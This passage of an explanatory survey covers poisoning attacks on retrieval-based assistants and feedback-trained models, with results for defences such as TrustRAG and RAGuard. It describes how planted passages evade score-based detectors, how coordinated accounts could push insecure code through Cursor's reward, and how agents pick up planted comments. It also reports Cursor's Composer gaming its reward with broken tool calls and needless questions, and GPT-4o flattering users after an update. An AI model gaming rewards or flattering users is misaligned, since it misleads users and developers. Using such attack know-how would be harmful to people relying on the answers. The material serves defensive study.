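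|---|---|---|
| From the clean corpus | $r_{c0}$ | $r_{c1}$ |
| From the poisoned corpus | $r_{p0}$ | $r_{p1}$ |

Each $r$ is the fraction of questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Prevention, $P$, is the fraction on which the defence turns the attacker's answer into some other answer when the corpus is poisoned. Introduction, $J$, is the fraction on which the reverse happens, so that the attacker's answer appears only with the defence on. The net reduction is the difference:

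$$N = P - J = r_{p0}-r_{p1}$$

The difference $H=r_{c1}-r_{c0}$ measures how much more often a system gives the attacker's answer on clean passages with the defence than without it. The sum $N+H$ is a common kind of contrast, which measures how much the defence shrinks the difference between poisoned and clean results. It can mislead because it also rises when the defended system gives the attacker's answer more often on clean passages. With TrustRAG and one planted passage on HotpotQA, $N$ was 0 and $H$ was 12 points, so the seemingly good contrast of 12 points came entirely from that increase.

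Dahal and Xiong planted PoisonedRAG texts for 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and Llama-3-8B answered from five passages. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and of RobustRAG's keyword method, and an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. A program first counted every answer that contained the attacker's words. By that count, with one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60.

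String matching also counts answers that mention the false claim but reject it, so Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the false claim while doubting or rejecting it. TrustRAG's answers are long enough to include such mentions, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions.

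GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. Each cell below gives two counts out of 100 answers, first those counted by string match and then those judged to endorse the claim.

| Dataset and planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG keywords | Caution in the prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, five | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
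| Natural Questions, one | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| Natural Questions, five | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG appeared useless when measured by string match, but it cut endorsements from 35 to 11. The request for caution raised them from 35 to 61. It also raised endorsements on the other dataset with one planted passage, for reasons that are unclear, and it had no clear benefit with five planted passages.

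The judge was often undecided, including on 10 of TrustRAG's 100 answers in the first row, so the remaining answers were not necessarily all safe. In a blind check of 95 answers, Dahal and Xiong agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 for which it gave a clear verdict. Small software details can affect the results as much as the scoring rule. An early version of their program saved only the first line of each answer from the keyword method, which lowered its string-match counts on HotpotQA from 60 and 91 to 23 and 26.

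These results come from adapted versions of the defences, tested on one small model with 100 questions per cell and groups of ten questions sharing planted passages. As in the benchmark, TrustRAG was the strongest of the defences both studies tested. The results also show why TrustRAG's reported success can vary so much between studies with different scoring rules.

### Odd retrieval scores

A detector can also use the retrieval scores instead of the text. In the earlier refund example, one planted page scored 0.93 and the genuine pages scored between 0.69 and 0.82, a wider spread than usual. With five planted pages, all the scores were between 0.90 and 0.93, so no score stood out.

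Dahal and Xiong measured the same effect. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of questions on clean passages, and had the system refuse to answer whenever the detector flagged a question. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, a detector based on gaps between the scores caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's words. With five planted passages, it caught none of 96. On Natural Questions, it caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. Neither loosening the threshold to flag 20 percent of questions on clean passages nor encoding clean and planted passages in the same way restored detection.

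The extra passages mainly helped the attack avoid detection. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, all 96 successful attacks also worked with only one of the planted passages and no honest ones. The other four replaced honest passages and evened out the scores. A company could reduce this problem by limiting how many retrieved passages come from one contributor, if the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

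### Planted text that needs honest text

Dahal and Xiong devised a split-knowledge attack, in which the attacker's answer is meant to follow only from combining a planted passage with an honest one. For example, an honest help page might say that business plans follow the refund terms for annual contracts, while a planted page says only that annual contracts are refundable for a year. A customer who asks about refunds for a business plan could then be told, falsely, that it is refundable for a year, although the planted page never mentions business plans.

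To test whether an answer really depended on both, they ran the model with the honest passage $A$ and the planted passage $B$, with each alone, and with neither, always keeping the other retrieved passages $\mathcal{H}$:

$$A+B+\mathcal{H},\qquad A+\mathcal{H},\qquad B+\mathcal{H},\qquad \mathcal{H}$$

The attack produced the target answer, by string match, on 27 of 311 questions. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough by itself. Only 7 were strict cases, in which the attacker's answer appears only when both passages are present. There were 2 strict cases with a different retriever and none with a 70-billion-parameter model. Retrieval was one obstacle, since both passages reached the model for only 149 questions.

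The attack is therefore weak so far, but it exposes a gap in defences that judge each passage alone, because the planted page may contain nothing that contradicts another page. The adapted TrustRAG blocked 6 of the 7 strict cases but introduced the target answer on 20 other questions, which raised the total number of questions with the target answer from 27 to 37. These counts again come from string matching, which the audit found overstates how often TrustRAG introduces the target answer. The keyword method also blocked 6 of the 7 strict cases and reduced the total to 25.

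### Keyword search alongside vectors

Keyword search ranks passages by how well they match the question's own words. The usual method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and to words that a passage repeats. A hybrid system mixes this score with the vector score, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector score, $\hat b$ the keyword score and $\alpha$ the weight on the vectors. Thornton tested the combined score against 50 of the two-document attacks described earlier, in the full set of posts from Security Stack Exchange. The attacker had optimised the documents for vector search only. Both documents reached the top five in 38 percent of attempts with vectors alone, and in none with 30, 50 or 70 percent of the weight on keywords. Adding keywords to the documents afterwards also failed in all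 25 configurations tested.

An attacker who optimised for both kinds of search from the start got both documents retrieved in all 25 attempts. The full attack, which also requires the documents to stay hidden from harmless questions, succeeded in 20 to 44 percent of attempts, and more often when keywords had more weight. By the same measure, the original attack on vector search succeeded in only 3 of 50 attempts, or 6 percent, so the informed attacker did better against the hybrid system, though this later test used a sample of 2,000 posts, which gave the planted documents less competition. Thornton concludes that the hybrid still makes attacks much harder, but bases this on comparing the full attack's success rates with a 38 percent rate for vector search that counts retrieval alone. Thornton also didn't measure whether the hybrid returned better or worse passages to honest users.

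Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) report in *RAGuard* that their poisoned passages rarely succeeded against BM25, which ranks passages by keywords, even without a defence. The success rate was zero when 5 to 20 percent of the records were poisoned and 1.1 percent when 30 percent were. A language model had created the poisoned passages by rewriting original ones to say something false while keeping most of their keywords, so the false versions gained no advantage in the ranking.

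This may not hold for other poisons. PoisonedRAG copies the question into its poisons, which supplies every word that a keyword search looks for, and Thornton's informed attacker matched the keywords completely. Shared keywords also don't explain the result, because a false passage with the same keywords as the honest one would be expected to outrank it about half the time. BM25 found the right passage for only 7 percent of the questions, and a system that retrieves so few relevant passages may also retrieve few poisons. Kumar and colleagues treat the result as a limit on what their poisons can test and don't recommend BM25 as a defence.

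### Removing one passage at a time

The 2026 RAGuard has two layers. The first trains the retriever to rank false rewrites below the honest originals. The second has the model answer once from all five passages and then five more times, each time leaving one out. It gives passage $i$ the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(\Delta H_i,0)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty drops when the passage is gone, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The system deletes the passage with the highest score before it writes the final answer.

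On Natural Questions with 10 percent of the records poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.1 percent of the time without a defence and 7.2 percent with the trained retriever. The leave-one-out filter reduced the rate to zero, as it did in every completed test. With 5 percent poisoned, training the retriever seemed to raise the rate, from 6.1 to 9.1 percent.

Kumar and colleagues ran each test with one random seed, and only 33 to 190 questions per condition were open to attack. Zero successes in 33 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 9 percent. No question had more than one poisoned passage among its top five retrieved passages, and the researchers tested none of the standard attacks, including PoisonedRAG.

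They also identify the main weakness. If two planted pages both list a one-year refund period, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. With four such pages and one honest page, the formula could single out the honest one, since removing it would increase the model's confidence. Kumar and colleagues have written software that repeats the test after each deletion, but haven't reported results for it.

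### Cost and lost answers

The defences differ greatly in how much overhead they add to each question and how much legitimate material they lose. Unless noted, the figures below are for Natural Questions without poison. The counts of lost answers come from Dahal and Xiong and include only answers that their judge could classify both with and without the defence.

| Defence | Extra work per question | Honest material lost |
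|---|---|---|
| Detector for odd scores | Almost none | Refuses about 1% of questions, by design |
| Caution in the prompt | Almost none | 13 of 83 correct answers |
| 2025 RAGuard | A small model scores 15 passages | 4% of honest passages |
| FilterRAG | A smaller model answers from each passage | 7.5 points of accuracy with GPT-3.5, under attack |
| RobustRAG keywords | One call per passage, plus a final one | 17 of 73 correct answers |
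| TrustRAG | Clustering, plus calls to resolve conflicts | 4 of 27 correct answers |
| 2026 RAGuard | Six calls instead of one, before the final answer | Not reported without poison |

TrustRAG's figure is the least certain because the judge couldn't decide whether 139 of its 200 answers to clean questions were correct. Dahal and Xiong draw no conclusion about how well it preserves good answers. *GuardRAG* (October 2026), which presents a filter, reports the share of honest passages removed as well as the share of poisoned ones. If other studies did the same, such losses would be easier to compare.

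### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can adapt once they know what a filter detects, and FilterRAG suggests this might take little effort. The filter normally matches words of similar meaning as well as identical words. When it counted only exact matches, the poisoned share of the passages it kept rose from 6.5 to 41.5 percent, and Edemacu and colleagues note that attackers could then evade it with synonyms. The researchers didn't test the normal version against anyone trying to evade it.

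Cheng and colleagues report that their 2025 filter, RAGuard, withstood two attacks designed to get past it. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested another filter, RAGDefender, against attacks that used synonyms, paraphrases or both, and reports that it resisted these attacks much better than existing defences did. Under the same conditions, the attacks succeeded against RobustRAG 73 to 80 percent of the time. In both studies, the people who built the defence also chose how the attacker would adapt.

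*TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that its layered defences reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on the full Natural Questions corpus from 79 percent to 1 percent, but that attacks adapted to the system exposed what the paper calls fundamental limitations. The layers could fail together because they all relied on the same retrieved passages. For example, if planted pages fill the assistant's results for a question about refunds, another filter that compares those pages with one another has no genuine page to compare them with.

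## What developers report about learning from their users

Developers can see how many people vote on a model's answers, how many of those people are hostile, and what happens after they release a model trained on the votes. A few developers have published some of what they saw.

### Hostile users of Tay and BlenderBot 3

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that soon began posting offensive messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but PCWorld noted that it did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay had also learned them. A chatbot can repeat a phrase on request without learning it, so it is unclear whether the attack changed what Tay had learned.

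When Meta's researchers opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022, they cited Tay as an example of the risk from hostile users. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* explains that Meta trained the model in large successive batches rather than during conversations, which left time to inspect the data. Meta AI (2022) said at the launch that its methods would filter suspicious feedback or give it less weight.

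Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the chatbot had by then collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, and called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a threshold they described as relatively arbitrary. They put the adversarial share of participants at about 30 percent, though by their counts 26 percent of conversations were adversarial.

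The share of hostile users depended on who came to the site. A small advertising campaign before the launch attracted far fewer of them than the press coverage and social media posts that followed. The software company therefore can't assume that a quarter of its own customers would behave this way. Also, the classifier measured offensive talk rather than false votes, and someone who insults a chatbot may still vote honestly.

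To check the votes, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view. The table shows the percentage of the bot's messages that the crowdworkers considered good.

| User's reaction to the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
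| Marked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Users' votes were informative even in hostile conversations. Crowdworkers rated liked messages 4 points higher than unmarked ones in those conversations, compared with 7 points higher in standard ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile conversations was probably genuine. Honest disagreement between users and crowdworkers was also common. In standard conversations, the crowdworkers approved of more than half the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

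In the first, smaller check in *BlenderBot 3*, crowdworkers agreed with 70 percent of likes and 79 percent of dislikes. A message counted as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers objected to it, which lowers agreement with likes and raises agreement with dislikes.

Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on 94,428 votes, and it agreed with unanimous crowdworker judgments 80.7 percent of the time. Filtering the votes with Ju and colleagues' method of removing suspect users raised this to 82 percent. Training on 22,928 paid crowdworker judgments gave 88.8 percent, and combining them with the filtered votes gave 89.2 percent. Since the test labels also came from crowdworkers, the comparison favours the paid judgments.

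The final model, BlenderBot 3x, learned from users' votes indirectly. The team trained a reward model on votes, paid judgments and safety datasets, then used it with a safety classifier to relabel the bot's past messages as good or bad. They discarded positive examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages. In trials on a smaller model, training on what users had written made the chatbot worse, and training directly on their votes did not significantly improve it. Crowdworkers judged 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, up from 85.3 percent for its predecessor.

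Xu and colleagues also published a stricter selection of the data, with only the conversations in which the user never set off a safety classifier. Neither this selection nor the filter on unsafe users would stop a polite customer who repeatedly approved a false refund claim. The paid judgments might limit the damage if they covered the same subject.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also changed how memory was used and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

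OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish a formula, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and two points lower on the signal from votes. If the votes get a weight of $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the frank answer's lead is

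$$(1-w)-2w = 1-3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds one third, even though the frank answer still scores a full point higher on the primary signal. OpenAI says that votes probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it doesn't blame the votes alone. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The model's results in offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI measures votes, among other things, in these tests, so the same kind of feedback helped both to train the model and to judge it. If votes reward flattery, a model that flatters more will tend to do well in such a test.

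Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The company released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour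 even if the A/B results were good. Some future updates would go to volunteers first.

Without any attack, votes from ordinary users, together with OpenAI's other changes, shifted the behaviour of a model in a product with 500 million weekly users. This makes it more believable that poisoned votes could affect a commercial model, but it doesn't show that a small group could supply enough of them. Many honest voters presumably preferred agreeable answers on almost any subject. An attacker's false claim would lack that support and apply to only one subject, but it would be harder to notice because only people who asked about that subject would see it.

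### Hearts as a reward at Meta

OpenAI did not disclose how many votes it used or how much weight it gave them. Meta has published more detail about a similar system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10 percent of them with hearts. An answer with a heart therefore had about 110 times the weight of one without.

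Users give hearts so rarely that an attacker might not need to outnumber satisfied users. If honest users never gave a heart to a particular false answer, but an attacker gave it one slightly more than once in every thousand times it appeared, the answer would receive hearts at an above-average rate. The reward model would still have to learn to distinguish that answer from similar ones, and a few hearts among 100,000 might not be enough for that.

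Han and colleagues combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They trained two versions, both with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and set the weight on hearts to 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and 28 percent with the higher one, compared with a version trained without the heart reward. The higher weight also reduced helpfulness more, while safety fell by similar amounts in both versions. Too much emphasis on hearts could lead the model to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

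The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to a refusal. Filtering out such examples with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. Han and colleagues therefore did little filtering and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the adversarial examples left in the data. That reward could counteract votes for harmful answers, but it would probably score a polite false statement about refunds as safe. The helpfulness reward, which was trained on expert annotations, would be more likely to catch it.

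### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, learns from what programmers do with the models' suggestions, so its users influence training without casting a vote. One of its models, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

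$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the estimated chance that users will accept it is at least 25 percent. The actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code. Training uses a policy gradient method, a family that includes PPO. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

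In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that each round converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version for regressions. New versions can reach users as often as every five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

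Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

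The broken calls show a risk of deleting feedback to keep training data clean. If the software company discarded all votes on refund answers after a suspicious burst of approvals, it would also lose the honest disapprovals that could correct a false answer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is harder in live use than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done and complain when the model fails. This argument holds for users with honest aims, but an attacker's accounts could keep accepting bad code without complaint.

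The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another stage of Composer's training, which uses reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions and rewards correct, concise and well-designed code. Users can't change those rewards just by accepting edits in the live product.

### What an attacker with many accounts could reach

An attacker could use many Cursor accounts to accept insecure code whenever the model suggests it. When Hillel and colleagues poisoned a model with votes alone, insecure code was the goal that carried over best to open-ended answers. Under Tab's simplified reward, if honest users always rejected insecure suggestions and the attacker always accepted them, the average reward would be positive if the attacker's accounts received more than a quarter of those suggestions. The required share would be smaller if some honest users accepted the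 code without noticing the flaw.

The attacker's share of all activity could be much smaller. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million in 1.5 to 2 hours. A thousand accounts making 100 requests each in that time would contribute 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the total. The attacker's requests could still make up a quarter of those involving an obscure programming library. But few other people would use that library, so few would see the insecure suggestion unless the model also began making it elsewhere.

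Frequent updates would let an attacker see the effect of one attempt and adjust the next within hours. They also give honest users more chances to reject a bad suggestion before it becomes established. Which effect matters more would depend on how many honest users see the suggestion. Cursor has published no experiment on this.

Cursor's published controls mostly address accidental failures. Its regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' work, but a flaw limited to one library would probably go undetected unless a test covered it. Large training batches reduce the influence of any one account, and monitoring may reveal broad changes such as the drop in edits. Neither post mentions a limit on how much one account can contribute or a check for coordinated accounts, though Cursor may have such controls without publishing them.

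### What happens to a vote

People who use ChatGPT can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This policy brings in votes from people who would otherwise contribute nothing, but any text an attacker pasted into the conversation can accompany the vote.

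When a user votes on an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for training*. The stored data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the conversation. This exclusion makes a poisoned document less likely to enter the training data along with a vote, though the model's answer might still repeat the document's false claim.

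Anthropic also separates feedback from user and customer IDs before using it. This protects privacy but makes it harder to recognise a person who repeatedly votes for the same falsehood. A company that wants to protect privacy and still detect repeat voting could check each account's voting record before removing the IDs, or replace the IDs with random labels that still group votes from the same account.

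### No confirmed attack on a commercial model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a commercial language model through user feedback. Tay comes closest, but Microsoft never explained the attack, and none of the available accounts involves votes. Attackers may have had little reason to try, since planting a web page is often easier and works sooner. The absence of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. If a successful attack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, hearing nothing would reduce the odds that one had occurred by only a tenth.

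The chance of discovery could well be that low. Votes and training records stay inside the company, whereas anyone can find false stories planted on a public website, as happened with the Reddit campaign in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). A customer who gets a false answer about refunds would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and even a developer who investigated might not find the cause. OpenAI had full access to its own records, and the change in GPT-4o's behaviour was obvious within days, yet a week after the release the company could offer only an early assessment of which changes might have contributed.

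## Planted documents tested or found in live assistants

Outsiders can look for the effects of planted documents in live products by asking public chatbots questions. Some people have published a false page and waited for it to appear in answers. Others have audited chatbots by asking about falsehoods that were already online. Incident and vulnerability reports describe planted material found in use, or weaknesses that security researchers demonstrated in a particular product.

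### A false page about hot dogs

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. The other names were invented or belonged to journalists who had agreed to take part. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews above Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

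Germain described the test in an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also posted a page about fictional traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched Google for the subject during the conversation, the AI Overview named two of the officers. Germain's site gets little traffic, so the page reached the assistants without a large readership.

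Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, later published a page that ranked herself first, but the assistant kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages supported his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, exposing a planted falsehood can make it easier for a search tool to find.

The test shows that one planted page can reach the users of several major products without special access, but not how often this would work. Neither account reports how many times Germain asked each assistant, and he chose a subject on which no honest page contradicted his claims. The accounts also don't specify whether Claude retrieved the page and rejected it or never retrieved it.

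Germain also found assistants repeating commercial material on serious subjects, such as a company's fake study of a medical product and sponsored content about personal finance. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44 percent of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. A reader who visits such a page can see who wrote it, but may not notice who wrote it when an assistant summarises it. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

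### Questions with few good sources

Google's search statistics for Germain's subject showed a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so his page had almost no competition. Futurism explains that the trick targets questions an assistant can't answer from its training data and has to look up on the web.

Researchers call a subject that good sources barely cover a data void. In a data void, an attacker can more easily get a planted page retrieved and get the model to accept its claims. If no legitimate page answers the question, the planted page only has to match the question better than unrelated pages do, and nothing in the other retrieved passages or the model's training contradicts it. A false claim about ordinary refunds would compete with the software company's own policy page. A false claim about refunds for customers who move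 abroad would face much less competition if the company has never published an answer.

The wording of a question about an obscure rumour can also favour the false page. Someone who has heard that the Pentagon runs 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia will probably type those details into the question, and the pages that started the rumour contain them too. The user in effect creates the match that attackers in laboratory studies produce by copying the expected question into the document. Lawfare describes how a story's specific terms can spread from fringe outlets across the web until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce the falsehood. Accurate pages seldom contain those terms until enough people believe the story for journalists to check it.

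### Short comments on pages that agents already read

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead to the same few pages, even though the searches vary and an attacker can't predict them. Anyone can add text to many of these pages.

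The Cornell Tech researchers gave three open research systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a Mexican restaurant near Austin. Pages from Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar sites made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs the systems retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, at least one of these pages came up for more than one question. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners.

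The attack used about 13 words, written by a language model, to promote an invented product or service. The researchers ran real Google searches, intercepted the results, and added the words to the short extract of one frequently retrieved page before the agent saw it, without posting them online. If a search didn't return that page, they left the results unchanged. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

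| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered extract reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The same, counting only runs that the extract reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known result, 38 to 51 percent, is in the last row. Over all runs, about a fifth to a third of the reports named the product, or slightly more with STORM. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The planted text made up 0.5 to 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, and 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the product.

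The experiment was harder than a real attack in one way, because the planted words always came last, where a system that shortens its sources may cut them off. It was easier in other ways, because the researchers chose the target page from the agents' own search records for the same questions, and a real comment would also have to survive moderation, enter the search engine's index and be chosen for the extract.

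Results also depended on the topic. When the altered extract reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models treat an unknown cryptocurrency more cautiously. For weight-loss supplements, no altered page reached any agent, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the search results.

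OpenAI's and Google's research agents search on the companies' own servers, so testing the attack on them would have required posting false text online, which the researchers considered unethical. Instead, they counted how often each agent cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's. Citations are an incomplete record of what an agent reads, but this difference suggests that results from one research agent may not apply to another.

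After press coverage of an early draft, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already posting such material there, and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from similar communities. In the simulation, the planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10 percent) named a supplement that doesn't exist.

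Filtering out such comments is difficult. Extracts with planted text scored slightly higher than ordinary user posts on three measures of fluency, so a perplexity filter would tend to discard the ordinary posts first. Google changed its spam policy in 2026, but it can enforce such a policy only if it recognises the spam, and a 13-word recommendation planted in a genuine thread looks much like one from a satisfied customer. None of the tests described here compared AI answers before and after the change, so they can't show whether it helped.

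### Why two audits of the same network disagree

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots did so 33 percent of the time.

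NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, asking each chatbot about every claim in three styles, for a total of 450 answers. UNITED24 Media reports that all ten repeated some of the claims and that seven cited the network's sites directly. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5 percent of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2 percent identified it as disinformation and 18.2 percent were inconclusive.

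An academic audit a few weeks later found a much lower rate. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. An informal check by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) was consistent with this. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims as false and linked to fact-checkers.

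The choice of claims explains only part of the difference. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and account for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 failures had been answers to those five questions, the failure rate on them would be 13 percent, below NewsGuard's 33 percent. The other ten NewsGuard claims may have been harder, and at least six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested were not in the academic audit.

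The style of the prompts probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and requested an explanation with sources, which encourages a chatbot to check the claim. NewsGuard used three styles: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Suppose a chatbot repeats a claim in 15 percent of its answers to the first two styles and 70 percent of its answers to the third. The average is 33 percent, but a person asking in good faith would see the falsehood less than half as often. Alyukov and colleagues point out that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so the figures in this example are invented.

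They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published breakdown has a separate category for answers that flagged the claim, so it's unclear how much mixing took place. Their own failure rate depends little on how borderline answers are scored. About ten answers presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", and counting them all as failures would raise the rate from 5 to roughly 7 percent.

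How often an assistant cited the Pravda network was a poor guide to how often it supported false claims. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one, but only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim.

### A gap in the news or a deliberate attack

The academic audit also compared well-known claims with obscure ones. The rates in the last column follow from the study's design, which had 32 answers per question.

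| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda's stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

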